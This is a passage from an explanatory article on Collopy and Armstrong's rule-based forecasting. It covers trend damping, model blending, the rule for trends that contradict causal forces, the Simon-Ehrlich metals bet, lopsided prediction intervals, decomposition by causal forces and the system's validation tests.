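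Rule 95 then multiplies the trend by (1 − D)^(h−1), where h is the number of years ahead. This leaves two ways to calculate the total rise. One is to shrink each year's change and add up the changes:

T × [1 + (1 − D) + (1 − D)² + … + (1 − D)^(h−1)]

Here T is the long-range trend per year. The other method is to shrink the trend once, for year h, and apply the shrunken trend to all h years, which gives h × T × (1 − D)^(h−1). With a trend of 10 and a D of 10 percent, the rise after six years is 46.9 by the first method and 35.4 by the second.

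Collopy and Armstrong's wording fits either method, but the second can make a forecast change direction when nothing in the data or the label points to a change. With D at 40 percent, for example, the total rise would be 10 after one year, 12 after two and 10.8 after three. Adding up yearly changes avoids this. Gardner (1999), in *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing*, gives a formula for damped-trend smoothing that also adds up yearly changes, though he damps the first year too and estimates the damping from the data. The worked example below therefore adds up yearly changes.

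### Blending the two models

The forecast for the first year comes entirely from the short-range model, and the long-range model gains weight with each further year. Rule 97 covers the usual case, in which both models point the same way or the forces are unknown. Its formula for the long-range share simplifies to (h − 1)/B, where h is the forecast year and B is the blend period in years. With a blend period of six, the share is 0 in year 1, a sixth in year 2, a half in year 4 and five sixths in year 6.

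The note attached to the rule gives a different final figure, 100 percent in the last year of the blend period. Adya and Lusk likewise use the long-range model alone for the sixth year. Dividing by B − 1 instead of B would produce that result. But rule 92 defines B as the number of periods "before" the long-range model reaches 100 percent, which fits the printed formula, where the model's share reaches 100 percent in year 7. A forecaster has to choose one version and use it consistently.

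Rules 98 and 99 apply when the short-range and long-range models point in opposite directions. If the causal forces agree with the long-range model, the forecaster moves to it quickly. If they agree with the short-range model, the forecaster moves away from it slowly. The formulas are garbled in the copy of the paper in the University of Munich's economics archive, but the fragments look like a sum up to h divided by a sum up to B.

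For a blend period of six, sums of whole numbers could set the long-range shares. Dividing 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on by 21, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 6, gives shares of 5, 14, 29, 48, 71 and 100 percent, which rise slowly at first. Adding the numbers in reverse order, from 6 down, gives 29, 52, 71, 86, 95 and 100 percent. It is uncertain whether Collopy and Armstrong used these exact shares.

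### One series with three labels

An invented annual series now stands at 200. It is additive and stable, both its trends point up, and its R-squared is 0.95. The fitted line rises by 10 a year, while Holt's method gives a rise of 8 and Brown's gives 6. The basic trend is steady and statistically significant, there are no unusual values, and the last six moves were not all in the same direction. To keep the focus on the trend, the example assumes that all four methods put the level at 200 and that last year's forecast was exact. It ignores the fact that a growth label would also raise Brown's smoothing fractions slightly in the full system.

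With a growth label, the long-range weights start at 0, 20, 40 and 40 percent for the random walk, the line, Holt's method and Brown's method. Only rule 85 applies, and it adds 15 points to the line's weight, so the weights become 0, 35, 32.5 and 32.5 percent. The trend is 0.35 × 10 + 0.325 × 8 + 0.325 × 6 = 8.05 a year. The only damping is for noise, so D is 0.05/6, or about 0.008.

When the label is unknown, 5 points also move from the line to the random walk, and the trend falls to 7.55. D is about 0.067, the sum of 0.05 for the missing label and 2 × 0.05/6 for noise.

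With a decay label, both trends contradict the forces. Rule 77, the long-range counterpart of rule 41, moves 15 points to the random walk, 5 from each of the other methods. Rule 79, the counterpart of rule 43, would then take 30 points from the line, but the line has only 15 left, so it drops to zero and the smoothing methods share those 15 points. Rule 85 gives 15 points back to the line. The weights end at 15, 15, 35 and 35, and the trend is 6.4. D is 0.10 for the two contrary trends plus 2 × 0.05/6 for noise, or about 0.117.

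The short-range model uses the same steps except rule 85. Its trends are 7.6, 7.1 and 5.95 a year, and the rules do not damp them.

| | Growth | Unknown | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range weight on the random walk | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Long-range weight on the fitted line | 35% | 30% | 15% |
| Long-range weight on Holt's and Brown's together | 65% | 65% | 70% |
| Long-range trend per year before damping | 8.05 | 7.55 | 6.40 |
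| Damping factor D | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Share of the yearly trend left in year 6 | 96% | 71% | 54% |
| Forecast for year 1 | 207.6 | 207.1 | 206.0 |
| Forecast for year 6 | 247.0 | 239.1 | 229.9 |

For year 6 under the decay label, for example, the damped yearly changes add up to 4.5 times the trend of 6.4, or 28.8, so the long-range forecast is 200 + 28.8 = 228.8. The short-range forecast is 200 + 6 × 5.95 = 235.7. Five sixths of the long-range forecast plus one sixth of the short-range forecast is 229.9.

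The three forecasts are within 2 of each other in year 1 and 17 apart in year 6. This fits the test in which using the labels made almost no difference one year ahead and a larger difference six years ahead. The damping and the weights contribute about equally to the difference between growth and decay.

Even with the decay label, the forecast rises by 30 over six years, which will seem strange to a forecaster who is sure that the forces push the series down. When the forces contradict both trends, Collopy, Armstrong and Adya recommend a "heavy weight on random walk with strong damping" in a chart in their 2001 chapter. But the printed rules leave 85 percent of the weight on the methods that project a rise.

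A label can change the forecast much more when the two trends disagree. Suppose the line still rises by 10 a year but the series has recently turned, so that Holt's method gives a trend of −6 a year and Brown's gives −4. With a growth label, the short-range trend is 1.0 a year and the long-range trend is 1.9. With a decay label, rule 43 and its twin move 30 percentage points of weight from the line to the smoothing methods, and the trends become −3.5 and −2.6. The forecast for year 6 is then about 208 with growth and 187 with decay. The forecaster's judgment now determines whether the forecast rises or falls, and not just how fast it rises, as in the first example.

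The example also shows which ambiguities in the printed rules matter. Using the long-range model alone in year 6 changes each of the three forecasts in the table by at most about 1. Applying the damped trend to all six years at once would lower the decay forecast from 229.9 to about 223. Starting the long-range trend from Adya and Lusk's 60 and 40 percent, and then applying rule 85, would raise the growth trend from 8.05 to 9.5 a year and the forecast for year 6 from 247 to about 254. That increase in the forecast is nearly as large as the difference between a growth label and an unknown one.

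### Errors in the rules

Adya and colleagues found mistakes of this kind when they translated the program, which was written in Pascal and ran under Apple's HyperCard, into C. Ten of the 99 rules differed between the program and the 1992 paper. The program was right for six of them and the paper for the other four.

Anyone who builds the system from the printed list will get six rules that Collopy and Armstrong never ran. The four programming errors affect the published accuracy figures, because the program that produced those figures did not quite work as intended.

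Adya and colleagues report that correcting the rules did not significantly change the results. *Corrections to rule-based forecasting* (Adya, 2000) gives the details and reports no noticeable gain in accuracy on some of the original data. The 2001 chapter describes the gains as small.

This is reassuring about the 1992 results, but it does not show that the numbers in the rules are right. Collopy and Armstrong report that some rules applied to all 126 series and others to none, so an error in a rarely used rule would barely affect the overall results. A median also hides changes that affect only a few series. Accuracy probably depends much more on a few widely used rules, and on generally trusting doubtful trends less, than on whether a given rule makes an adjustment of 5 points or 10.

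Adya and Lusk tested how few rules a person needs. They kept 12 rules for adjusting the weights and the four blending rules, and gave them to 24 graduate students on a forecasting course in Germany. Each student forecast up to three series with the 12 rules and another three with a set of 65. The median error was 11.7 percent with the short set and 11.9 percent with the long one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most students finished in a morning when they used the short set, but all of them also needed the afternoon when they used the long one.

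Before the course, the same group had a median error of 14.1 percent on series from the same pool and did slightly worse than a random walk. The improvement cannot all be credited to the rules, since the students had taken a forecasting course in between. A program applying the 65 rules had a median error of 6.4 percent, although on only 12 series. Adya and Lusk attribute the students' larger errors to the difficulty of keeping so many rules in mind.

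## Using one rule alone: drop a trend that contradicts the forces

One rule from this research is easy to remember and can be used without a computer program. Armstrong and Collopy state it in their 1993 paper: "Do not extrapolate trends if they are contrary to causal forces." The forecaster labels the series, fits any method that estimates a trend, and checks whether the trend runs against the label. If it does, the series is *contrary*, and the forecaster drops the trend and uses the last observed value as the forecast for every future year. Otherwise, the forecaster keeps the method's forecast.

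| Label | Keep the trend | Drop the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | If it points up | If it points down |
| Decay | If it points down | If it points up |
| Opposing | Never | Always |
| Regressing | If it points towards the mean | If it points away from the mean |
| Supporting or unknown | Always | Never |

For the invented firm with sales of 146, Holt's method forecast 156, 162 and 168 for the next three years. A growth label leaves those forecasts unchanged, while a decay label replaces them with 146 each year. The single rule is more drastic than the full set of rules. For the series that stood at 200 with both trends rising, the full set with a decay label forecast 229.9 in year 6, while the single rule with the same label forecasts 200.

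The rule never forecasts a reversal. A growth label on a falling series produces a flat line and not a rising one.

The tests used the last observation as the forecast. Armstrong's 2015 review of forecasting research describes the rule slightly differently, as removing the trend term from Holt's method. Holt's estimate of the firm's current level was 150, so removing only the trend would give a forecast of 150 instead of 146, the last observation.

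### The test on the M-competition series

Armstrong and Collopy ran Holt's method on their 126 annual series and sorted them by whether Holt's trend agreed with the label. The table gives the geometric mean of the ratio of Holt's error to the random walk's.

| Trend and forces | One year ahead | Six years ahead | Cumulative, years 1 to 6 | Number of series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 84 |
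| Forces unknown | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 22 |
| Contrary | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 20 |

Dropping every trend as a precaution would have roughly doubled the error on the 84 consistent series. Keeping the trend also helped when the forces were unknown. Holt's method did worse than a forecast of no change only on the contrary series.

On those 20 series, dropping the trend cut the median absolute percentage error from 8.3 to 6.8 one year ahead and from 19.9 to 11.9 six years ahead, reductions of 18 and 40 percent. But the table's six-year ratio of 0.90 conflicts with the six-year reduction, since a ratio below 1 means that Holt's method beat the random walk. Armstrong and Collopy do not comment on the conflict. A few series that Holt's method happened to forecast almost exactly could explain it. With 20 series, a single score at the lower limit of 0.01 that they set multiplies the geometric mean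 by 0.79 but barely moves a median. They had recommended the median relative absolute error for small samples but do not report it here, so the 40 percent reduction is less certain than it looks.

Series labelled "opposing" also make up a good part of the contrary group. The published percentages imply that eight of the labelled series had opposing forces, and these count as contrary whichever way the trend runs. That leaves at most 12 series in which a forecaster expected one direction and the data showed the other.

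### Four more data sets

Armstrong and Collopy then tried the rule on data from outside the competition. They fitted Holt's method to the first part of each series, made forecasts, added one period and repeated the process until the series ended. Their long-range forecasts were six years ahead for annual data and 18 quarters ahead for quarterly data. Which trends counted as contrary varied between data sets.

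The *unit product sales* data came from Steven Schnaars, who had collected 103 annual series. Armstrong and Collopy took half of these and could identify the forces for about half of that sample. They assigned the labels themselves, as they had for the competition series, and used only the labels that were clear. Holt's trend contradicted the label at 24 percent of 255 starting points.

The *Weatherhead* data were 26 annual economic and demographic series from public sources. The authors excluded four whose forces were unknown and labelled the other 22 in the same way. Trends contradicted the forces at 18 percent of 417 starting points.

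For the ten *Chinese epidemics*, the mechanical test was whether the yearly change was decreasing. Taken literally, this also includes an epidemic that is falling faster each year, even though its downward trend agrees with the downward forces.

The *US Navy* data were quarterly numbers of personnel in nine pay grades. Armstrong and Collopy reasoned that staff numbers resemble an inventory, so the forces would often be opposing. They expected some grades to have growth or other forces but did not know which, so they counted every Navy forecast as contrary.

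| Data set | Short-range forecasts | Holt's error | Random walk's error | Long-range forecasts | Holt's error | Random walk's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese epidemics | 121 | 27.7 | 25.0 | 95 | 133.0 | 71.8 |
| Unit product sales | 60 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 32 | 28.1 | 18.0 |
| Navy personnel | 688 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 535 | 20.1 | 12.8 |
| Weatherhead | 74 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 61 | 35.6 | 16.2 |

The random walk had the lower median absolute percentage error in all eight comparisons. Averaged over the four data sets, it cut the error by about 17 percent one step ahead and 43 percent at long range.

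Almost three quarters of these forecasts come from the Navy data, which test a blanket assumption about one kind of series, with no judgment about individual cases. The averages give each data set equal weight, so the Navy data have little effect on the results. Without them, the reductions would be 16 and 46 percent. Without the epidemics as well, the reductions would be 19 and 46 percent, although only 93 long-range forecasts would remain.

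A more serious gap is that the paper gives no results for the consistent forecasts in these four data sets. If the random walk also beat Holt's method on those, the results would show only that Holt's method suits such data badly, not that the labels help. This is a real possibility for the product sales, where the first forecasts used only six years of history. The paper shows only for the competition series that trends improve forecasts when they agree with the label and make them worse when they do not.

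### How much the rule gains overall

The rule changes nothing when the trend and the forces agree, so its average benefit depends on how often they conflict. In the three sets of economic data (the competition series, the product sales and the Weatherhead series), the trend contradicted the forces about 20 percent of the time, and dropping it in those cases cut the error of six-year-ahead forecasts by an average of 44 percent. Armstrong and Collopy multiply the two figures (0.44 × 0.2 = 0.088) to get a gain of almost 9 percent across all six-year-ahead forecasts. For one-year-ahead forecasts, the reduction was 18 percent, which gives an overall gain of less than 4 percent. For comparison, they estimate that averaging two extrapolation methods cuts errors by about 7 percent.

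The multiplication is rough because it assumes that contrary forecasts have errors of ordinary size. With geometric averages, which the paper mostly uses, the same inputs give about 11 percent. The paper also reports a larger gain of 19 percent for the four new data sets, but that figure assumes that 62 percent of trends are contrary. Most of those contrary trends are in the Navy data, and without the Navy data the share falls to about 30 percent.

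All of these gains are relative to using Holt's method for every series. A forecaster who already averages several methods or damps trends has less to gain, because both practices reduce the effect of a bad trend.

The contrary-series guideline lacks outside confirmation. For their 2015 review, Armstrong and two colleagues searched for experimental comparisons and wrote to the researchers whose work they cited, but they list only the 1993 paper under this guideline. By then they had also softened the advice from dropping a contrary trend to damping it heavily towards no change, though their evidence comes from dropping it completely. A reply in the same journal, *Is there a golden rule?* (2015), accepts the review's general preference for caution but gives two counterexamples to its guidelines and warns against applying simple rules without looking at the data.

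### The bet on metal prices

Armstrong, Adya and Collopy illustrate the rule with a bet from 1980. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected a growing population to make raw materials scarce and expensive. The economist Julian Simon expected people to find new supplies and substitutes, and let Ehrlich choose the resources to bet on. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, whose prices had been rising. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains that the two men put $200 on each metal and agreed that the loser would pay however much the basket's inflation-adjusted value had changed by September 1990. All five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

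Armstrong, Adya and Collopy label the forces as decay, citing better prospecting and extraction, cheaper energy and transport, substitutes and freer trade. Holt's method extended the recent price rises steeply. Their full set of rules also forecast an increase at first, but over the ten years its forecasts shifted to the long-run downward trend. The single rule would have forecast no change. That would have been nearly right for nickel and chromium, which ended only slightly cheaper, but far too high for tin and tungsten, whose prices fell by more than 60 percent.

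They published these forecasts in 2001, more than a decade after Simon won the bet, and their reasons for the decay label are largely his. In 1980, a forecaster who found Ehrlich more convincing would have labelled the series "growth", and the rule would have kept the steep rise. Because the rule depends on the forecaster's view of the forces, it could not have settled an argument about what those forces were.

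Later work suggests that the decade favoured Simon. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet from every possible starting year between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 percent of the 98 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 10.5 percent, and 59 percent of the 25-year bets. The decade from 1980 was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich. *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats the metals as an investment portfolio and also finds that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chooses the amounts carefully. Our World in Data scores each metal separately, decade by decade, and gets a roughly even split.

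Human Progress' *Luck or insight* answers Kiel and colleagues by measuring prices in hours of work instead of dollars. Simon then wins 54.2 percent of the ten-year bets, or 69.9 percent excluding years when the United States was at war. The change of unit makes a large difference to the label. Between 1900 and 2019 the basket's dollar price rose about thirtyfold, but blue-collar pay rose more than two hundredfold. The hours needed to buy the basket therefore fell by 87 percent, which makes decay a reasonable label for its price in hours.

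It is much harder to defend for the inflation-adjusted dollar prices in the actual bet. Our World in Data finds that these have fluctuated around a fairly steady level since 1900. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, cites an index of 42 commodities with a modest upward trend since 1950. "Regressing" would describe such prices better. If the metals were above their usual level in 1980, as their later fall suggests, the rising trend would also have contradicted that label, and the forecast would have been the same flat one. The rule can therefore give the same forecast despite some mislabelling, as long as the label is not "growth" or "unknown".

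None of these replays tests the rule itself, because they include every starting year. A proper test would use only the starting years when recent prices were rising and compare Holt's forecasts with no-change forecasts.

### Lopsided prediction intervals

Tin and tungsten also show in which direction a flat forecast tends to be wrong. If the forces push down and the forecast stays level, the actual value will more often be below the forecast than above it. This affects the *prediction interval*, the range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. Forecasters usually extend it equally far above and below the forecast.

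That habit worked badly in the M-competition. Six years ahead, 33.1 percent of actual values were above the upper 95 percent limit for Holt's method and 8.8 percent were below the lower one, when 2.5 percent on each side would have been right. Armstrong and Collopy point out in their 2001 paper on intervals that widening the interval would not fix this, because it would then be too wide on one side and possibly still too narrow on the other.

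Part of the problem comes from measuring errors in ordinary units when the series grows by percentages. If a forecast of 100 could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the range is 50 to 200, which is lopsided in units but symmetric in logarithms. A range that is symmetric in units can go below zero, as it did for Ford's car sales. Armstrong and Collopy therefore measured errors in logarithms before testing whether contrary trends caused further lopsidedness.

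They used Holt's method to make 4,062 forecasts, one to six years ahead, for 18 series from the competition and the 26 Weatherhead series. The errors were roughly symmetric overall. For the contrary forecasts, however, actual figures fell on the side of the causal forces 81 percent of the time. The figure was 85 percent for growth and decay labels and 71 percent for opposing ones, which are harder to identify.

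The errors were also large. When the label was growth and Holt's trend pointed down, the median forecast was 20 percent too low in both data sets. When the label was decay and the trend pointed up, the median forecast was 26 percent too high. For opposing forces, the figures ranged from 9 percent too high to 56 percent too low, but each figure came from a single series.

For a contrary series, Armstrong and Collopy suggest dropping the trend, building a symmetric interval in logarithms from past forecast errors, then shifting it in the direction of the forces. For growth series, they propose a shift of about 20 percent. Suppose a firm's sales are 100 and falling, the label is growth, and 95 percent of past forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual figure. The interval is 67 to 150 before the shift and 80 to 180 after it. In their example of French car production, some actual values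 exceeded the unshifted upper limit, and a 20 percent shift would have brought them all inside the interval. That series was not one of the 18 used to estimate the shift, but they chose it as an illustration.

The 20 percent measures how far Holt's forecasts missed, but the procedure applies it to the flat forecast that replaces them. When Holt's trend points down, the flat forecast is usually already higher than Holt's, so the full shift may overcorrect. Armstrong and Collopy tried flat forecasts on the 225 contrary cases from the competition and found the errors only slightly more symmetric, which suggests that much of the bias remains. However, 162 of those cases came from two series labelled opposing, so the result is weak evidence about growth series.

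A single figure for all horizons is also doubtful because the errors leaned towards the forces much more often six years ahead than one year ahead. Armstrong and Collopy offered the shift as speculation and did not check how many actual values fell within the shifted intervals. A forecaster with a long enough record can do better by making flat forecasts from past years when the trend contradicted the forces, and measuring the typical error separately for each horizon.

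## Splitting a series that is pushed both ways

A label works badly when strong forces push a series in opposite directions. Collopy and Armstrong use road deaths in the United Kingdom as an example. More driving pushed deaths up, while safety improvements pushed them down. Labelling the series "growth" or "decay" ignores one of these forces. "Unknown" is accurate for the total, but it makes the rules shrink the trend even though the forecaster knows a good deal about both forces.

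*Decomposition by causal forces* gets around this by splitting the total into parts that each have one clear force:

deaths = distance driven × deaths per unit of distance

Distance driven has growth forces, and the death rate has decay forces. The forecaster extrapolates each part separately and multiplies the results.

In an invented country, people drive 100 billion kilometres a year, and the distance rises by 6 billion every year. There are 80 deaths per billion kilometres, and this rate falls by 5 percent a year.

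| | Billion km driven | Deaths per billion km | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years ago | 40 | 133.6 | 5,345 |
| Five years ago | 70 | 103.4 | 7,237 |
| Now | 100 | 80.0 | 8,000 |
| In five years | 130 | 61.9 | 8,047 |
| In ten years | 160 | 47.9 | 7,664 |

Deaths rose by 84 in the last year. Extending that rise gives about 8,840 deaths in ten years, and assuming no trend gives 8,000. Forecasting distance and the death rate separately gives 7,664, after a peak in the third year. Distance grows by 6 billion kilometres a year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total, while the death rate falls by the same percentage each year, so the falling rate eventually outweighs the growing distance. Total deaths so far are still rising, though more slowly, and none of the four component methods could forecast a peak from them, because each extends a straight line or a steady percentage.

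### When a split changes the forecast

Splitting a series does not always change the forecast. When a series is the product of two parts, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, which Hermans, Wets and Van den Bossche (2006) use for Belgian highways in *Describing the Evolution in the Number of Highway Deaths by a Decomposition*. If a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of each part over the same years, the two slopes add up to the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of the total, and the recombined forecast is identical to the direct one. The same is true of the random walk, and of Holt's method with the same settings for every series.

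A split therefore helps only if the forecaster treats the parts differently. In the invented country, the parts had different functional forms, since distance grew by a fixed amount and the death rate fell by a fixed percentage. Armstrong and Green, in *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, expect splitting to help most when the parts differ in suitable methods, available data and the direction of causal effects.

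Separate labels also let the rules treat the parts differently, which a single label on total deaths cannot do. If distance is rising and the death rate is falling, both trends match their labels, so the rules don't shrink them as they would if the causal forces were unknown. If the death rate has risen lately, the rule for contrary series drops that rise from the forecast but keeps the growth in distance.

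Road researchers had already seen what happens when a formula gets the balance of the two forces wrong. Hermans and colleagues describe a formula that Smeed derived in 1948 from deaths (D), cars (N) and population (P) in 20 countries:

D = 0.0003 × (N × P²)^(1/3)

Doubling the number of cars raises the predicted deaths by only 26 percent, so the formula predicts fewer deaths per car as cars become more common. But the predicted total can never fall while cars and population are both growing. In the early 1970s deaths fell in almost all Western countries, and the formula stopped working. In 1982 Appel split the number of accidents into exposure (the amount of travel) and risk, and found that risk was falling exponentially.

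### The four conditions

Splitting also brings new errors, so Collopy and Yokum, working with Armstrong, set four conditions for it:

- Uncertainty about the series is high.
- The forecaster knows the subject well enough to split the series into two or more parts with different forces.
- Those forces imply trends in different directions.
- The forecaster can forecast each part more accurately than the whole.

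The condition about uncertainty is there because a series that is already easy to forecast leaves little room for improvement.

The condition about knowledge matters because anyone can write any series as a product. Road deaths also equal umbrellas sold times deaths per umbrella sold, but that split is useless because nobody knows of a force that acts on deaths per umbrella. In a good split, each part has its own causes. Revenue from computers, for example, is the number sold, which grows, times the price, which falls. Spending on AI computing splits the same way.

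The forecaster checks the last condition with an ex ante test of the whole series and of each part. Suppose the median error is 9 percent for deaths, 4 percent for distance and 7 percent for the death rate. Both parts have smaller errors than the whole, so the forecaster splits the series. If the error for the death rate were 12 percent instead, the forecaster would keep the series whole and label it "unknown".

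When the record is too short for this check, Collopy and Yokum suggest comparing how much each series has varied in the past. That check is weaker because a part can follow its trend closely for years and then change direction.

### How errors combine

The check is necessary because multiplying two forecasts also multiplies their errors.

| Distance forecast | Death-rate forecast | Resulting forecast of deaths |
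|---|---|---|
| 20% too high | Exactly right | 20% too high |
| 20% too high | 20% too high | 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44) |
| 20% too low | 20% too low | 36% too low (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) |
| 20% too high | 20% too low | 4% too low (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96) |

In a 2014 draft of the review of forecasting research, Armstrong argues that the errors of the parts will probably differ in direction and offset each other, but forecasters can't count on this. If the two errors are unrelated and fairly small, the typical error of the product is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of 4 and 7 percent give a typical error of about 8 percent, slightly better than the 9 percent for forecasting deaths directly. Two errors of 8 percent would also pass the check, since both are below 9, but they give about 11 percent.

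So two parts can each be easier to forecast than the whole and still produce a worse forecast together. Collopy and Armstrong's 2001 wording is looser still, since it requires only that the forecaster can predict each part as well as the whole. A forecaster can guard against this problem with very little extra work by multiplying the parts' forecasts already made for past years and comparing the products with the actual totals.

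Errors in measuring the parts matter less if the forecaster notices them. In January 1999 a new counting method raised the recorded number of vehicles on Belgian highways. This lowered the calculated number of accidents per vehicle, but multiplying the two figures still gave the true number of accidents. A forecaster who mistook the jump for real growth might extend it into the future, and the errors in the two parts would then cancel only if the forecasting method treated both alike. Hermans and colleagues included a one-off step in their model to allow for the change.

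The Belgian model also treats deaths as the product of three parts, which are vehicles, accidents per vehicle and deaths per accident. Between 1993 and 2001 accidents rose while deaths stayed about level, so the flat total hid changes in the parts. A total can also hide opposite effects of the same cause, as when extra days with precipitation raised accidents per vehicle but lowered deaths per accident. However, a third part adds a third source of error, and three forecasts that are each 20 percent too high make the product 73 percent too high. The model also only reconstructed deaths in years it had been fitted to, so it shows that a split can explain the past but not that it improves forecasts.

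### Tests on road data

Collopy and Armstrong tested the method on UK series of road deaths, injuries and accidents. They forecast each series both directly and in parts, then added a year of data and repeated the process. Splitting reduced the error by 16 percent in the 150 forecasts where their check on the parts indicated that they should split the series, but raised it by 42 percent in the other 75, where the check indicated that they should not.

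The gain therefore depended entirely on the check. If ordinary errors were about the same size in both groups, splitting every time would have raised the average error by about 3 percent, while splitting only when the check favoured it would have lowered it by about 11 percent.

The 225 forecasts are much weaker evidence than 225 independent forecasts would be, because they come from three series that describe the same roads, and many of them cover overlapping years. Since 225 is three times 75, the check may have passed two of the series and failed the third. In that case, the check was right about all three series, which is encouraging but could easily be luck.

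Armstrong, Adya and Collopy also show a ten-year forecast of UK road deaths based on data up to 1967. The recombined forecast was more accurate than the direct one. But that decade includes the early 1970s, when road deaths fell in most Western countries, and they chose the example long afterwards.

### The 2005 study

Collopy, Yokum and Armstrong ran the main test. They used 12 annual series on car accidents, airline accidents, personal computer sales, airline revenues and cigarette production, ranging in length from 16 to 56 years. They forecast one to ten years ahead, again moving the starting point forward a year at a time.

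Splitting cut the median absolute percentage error by more than half for the nine series that met the conditions fully or partly, but made little difference for the three that did not meet them.

The standard behind "fully or partly" was loose, because a series needed to pass only one of two checks. According to the 2015 review, Armstrong and his two coauthors expected splitting to help if each part had a smaller error than the whole when tested on past data, or if each part varied less around its trend. This makes it less clear which condition matters, but it doesn't explain the large gain, because a loose standard should let in some poor candidates for splitting.

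A bigger concern is that the authors picked the 12 series, decided how to split them, and labelled the parts after the outcomes were known. They chose cases in which they could see forces pushing in opposite directions. By 2005, for example, it was well known that computers had kept getting cheaper. Someone choosing in 1980 might have included series in which one of the forces later faded, and splitting would have done worse on those. The forecasts used only earlier data, but that does not remove hindsight from the choice of series and parts.

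The 12 series also cover only five subjects, and series on the same subject probably rise and fall together. So the number of independent tests is closer to five than to 12, and far below the number of forecasts.

The figures differ between accounts. The study's abstract reports 800 forecasts, while the 2015 review reports 575. The study gives the error reduction for the nine series as 56 percent, the 2014 draft of the review gives 60 percent, and the published review gives 64 percent. Both versions of the review call the 56 percent a typographical error. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but the main finding does not depend on which figure is right, because all three are above 50 percent.

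The two tests also differed on series that fail the check. Splitting them raised the error by 42 percent in the UK road data but made little difference in the 2005 study. So few series failed in either test that the difference could be due to chance. It is safer to assume that ignoring the check can noticeably increase the error.

### Support from other kinds of splitting

The 2015 review lists only the 2005 study as evidence for splitting by causal forces. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists five works that cite Collopy and Yokum, two of them by Armstrong. The index is incomplete, but the short list suggests that few people have followed up the idea. In *Is there a golden rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos describe the evidence for many of the review's guidelines as slight and its error reductions as highly uncertain, and both descriptions fit the guideline on splitting by causal forces.

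*Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015) cites 16 earlier studies of various kinds of splitting. All of them found an improvement, and the average error reduction was 35 percent in the eight that measured it. This seems inconsistent with the 75 road forecasts that splitting made worse, and splitting probably also failed in some cases within the individual studies.

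Much of this research also concerns problems other than conflicting forces. In their own test, on US hotel and motel sales, Tessier and Armstrong separated the current level of sales from the expected change. Their errors fell by 29 and 45 percent because they started from a better estimate of current sales.

In three other studies, people estimated unfamiliar quantities, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Some estimated the total directly, while others estimated parts that the researchers multiplied. Armstrong and Green report that splitting the question reduced the error by 42 percent on average. Those people had no data on the quantities they were estimating. A forecaster with 20 years of data on road deaths already has a good starting point, and so has less to gain from splitting.

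For a new series that passes the check, the 16 percent reduction found in the road data is a safer guide than the 64 percent found in the nine series, though the method's developers produced both figures.

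## How the full system performed in tests and competitions

Collopy and Armstrong tested the whole system in their 1992 paper, whereas switching off the labels or dropping a contrary trend tests only one part of it. Other researchers later compared the system with a simpler method and built an automatic version, and the developers entered the system in a competition with 3,003 series.

### The 1992 validation

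Collopy and Armstrong used 126 annual series from the M-competition, 70 percent of its annual data. About a third were macroeconomic, another third came from single organisations, and the rest covered industries and populations. Most series were short, with a median of 21 years, which left 15 to forecast from after Collopy and Armstrong set aside the last six.

Collopy and Armstrong divided the series at random into four groups. They tuned the first version of the rules on 36 series and tested it on 18 others. Then they retuned the rules on all 54 and tested them on 36 new series. Finally, they retuned the rules on all 90 and tested the resulting version, which had 99 rules, on the last 36. They never tested a version on series used to tune it, but the results come from three different versions. They wanted to test the process of building rules more than any particular set of rules.

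They compared the rules with the random walk, the equal-weights average and a "typical method". The typical method was the one with the middle error among nine that experts had proposed for annual data. Its error is roughly what a forecaster could expect from choosing one of the nine without knowing which was best.

The table gives the median absolute percentage errors. The averages weight each batch by its number of series.

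| Method | One year, average | Six years, batch 1 (18 series) | Six years, batch 2 (36) | Six years, batch 3 (36) | Six years, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 5.8 | 30.1 | 24.7 | 25.2 | 26.0 |
| Typical method | 4.8 | 23.3 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 |
| Equal weights | 3.5 | 22.8 | 21.9 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Rule-based forecasting | 3.0 | 13.0 | 9.1 | 14.2 | 11.9 |

One year ahead, the rules were modestly more accurate than the equal-weights average, though the two tied in the second batch. Six years ahead, the rules' error was 42 percent lower.

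The 42 percent figure slightly overstates the rules' advantage, because the average had a larger error at that horizon than the typical single method. The component methods may have all missed in the same direction. Compared with the typical method, the rules reduced the six-year error by 37 percent.

The gain over equal weights also varied widely between batches. It was 43 percent in the first, 58 percent in the second and 23 percent in the third. Only the third batch tested the published list of 99 rules on new series, so its result is the most relevant for someone who wants to use that list, although it comes from just 36 series.

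Collopy and Armstrong tested whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance by comparing the two methods' errors series by series. They did this for each batch at one year, at six years and over the whole horizon. All nine comparisons favoured the rules, and five were statistically significant. When they pooled the batches, the advantage was significant at every horizon.

The rules were still less accurate than the simple average on many individual series. In the last batch, they had the smaller six-year error on 22 of the 36 series (61 percent). If both methods were equally likely to do better on each series, the rules would do better on at least 22 about 12 percent of the time.

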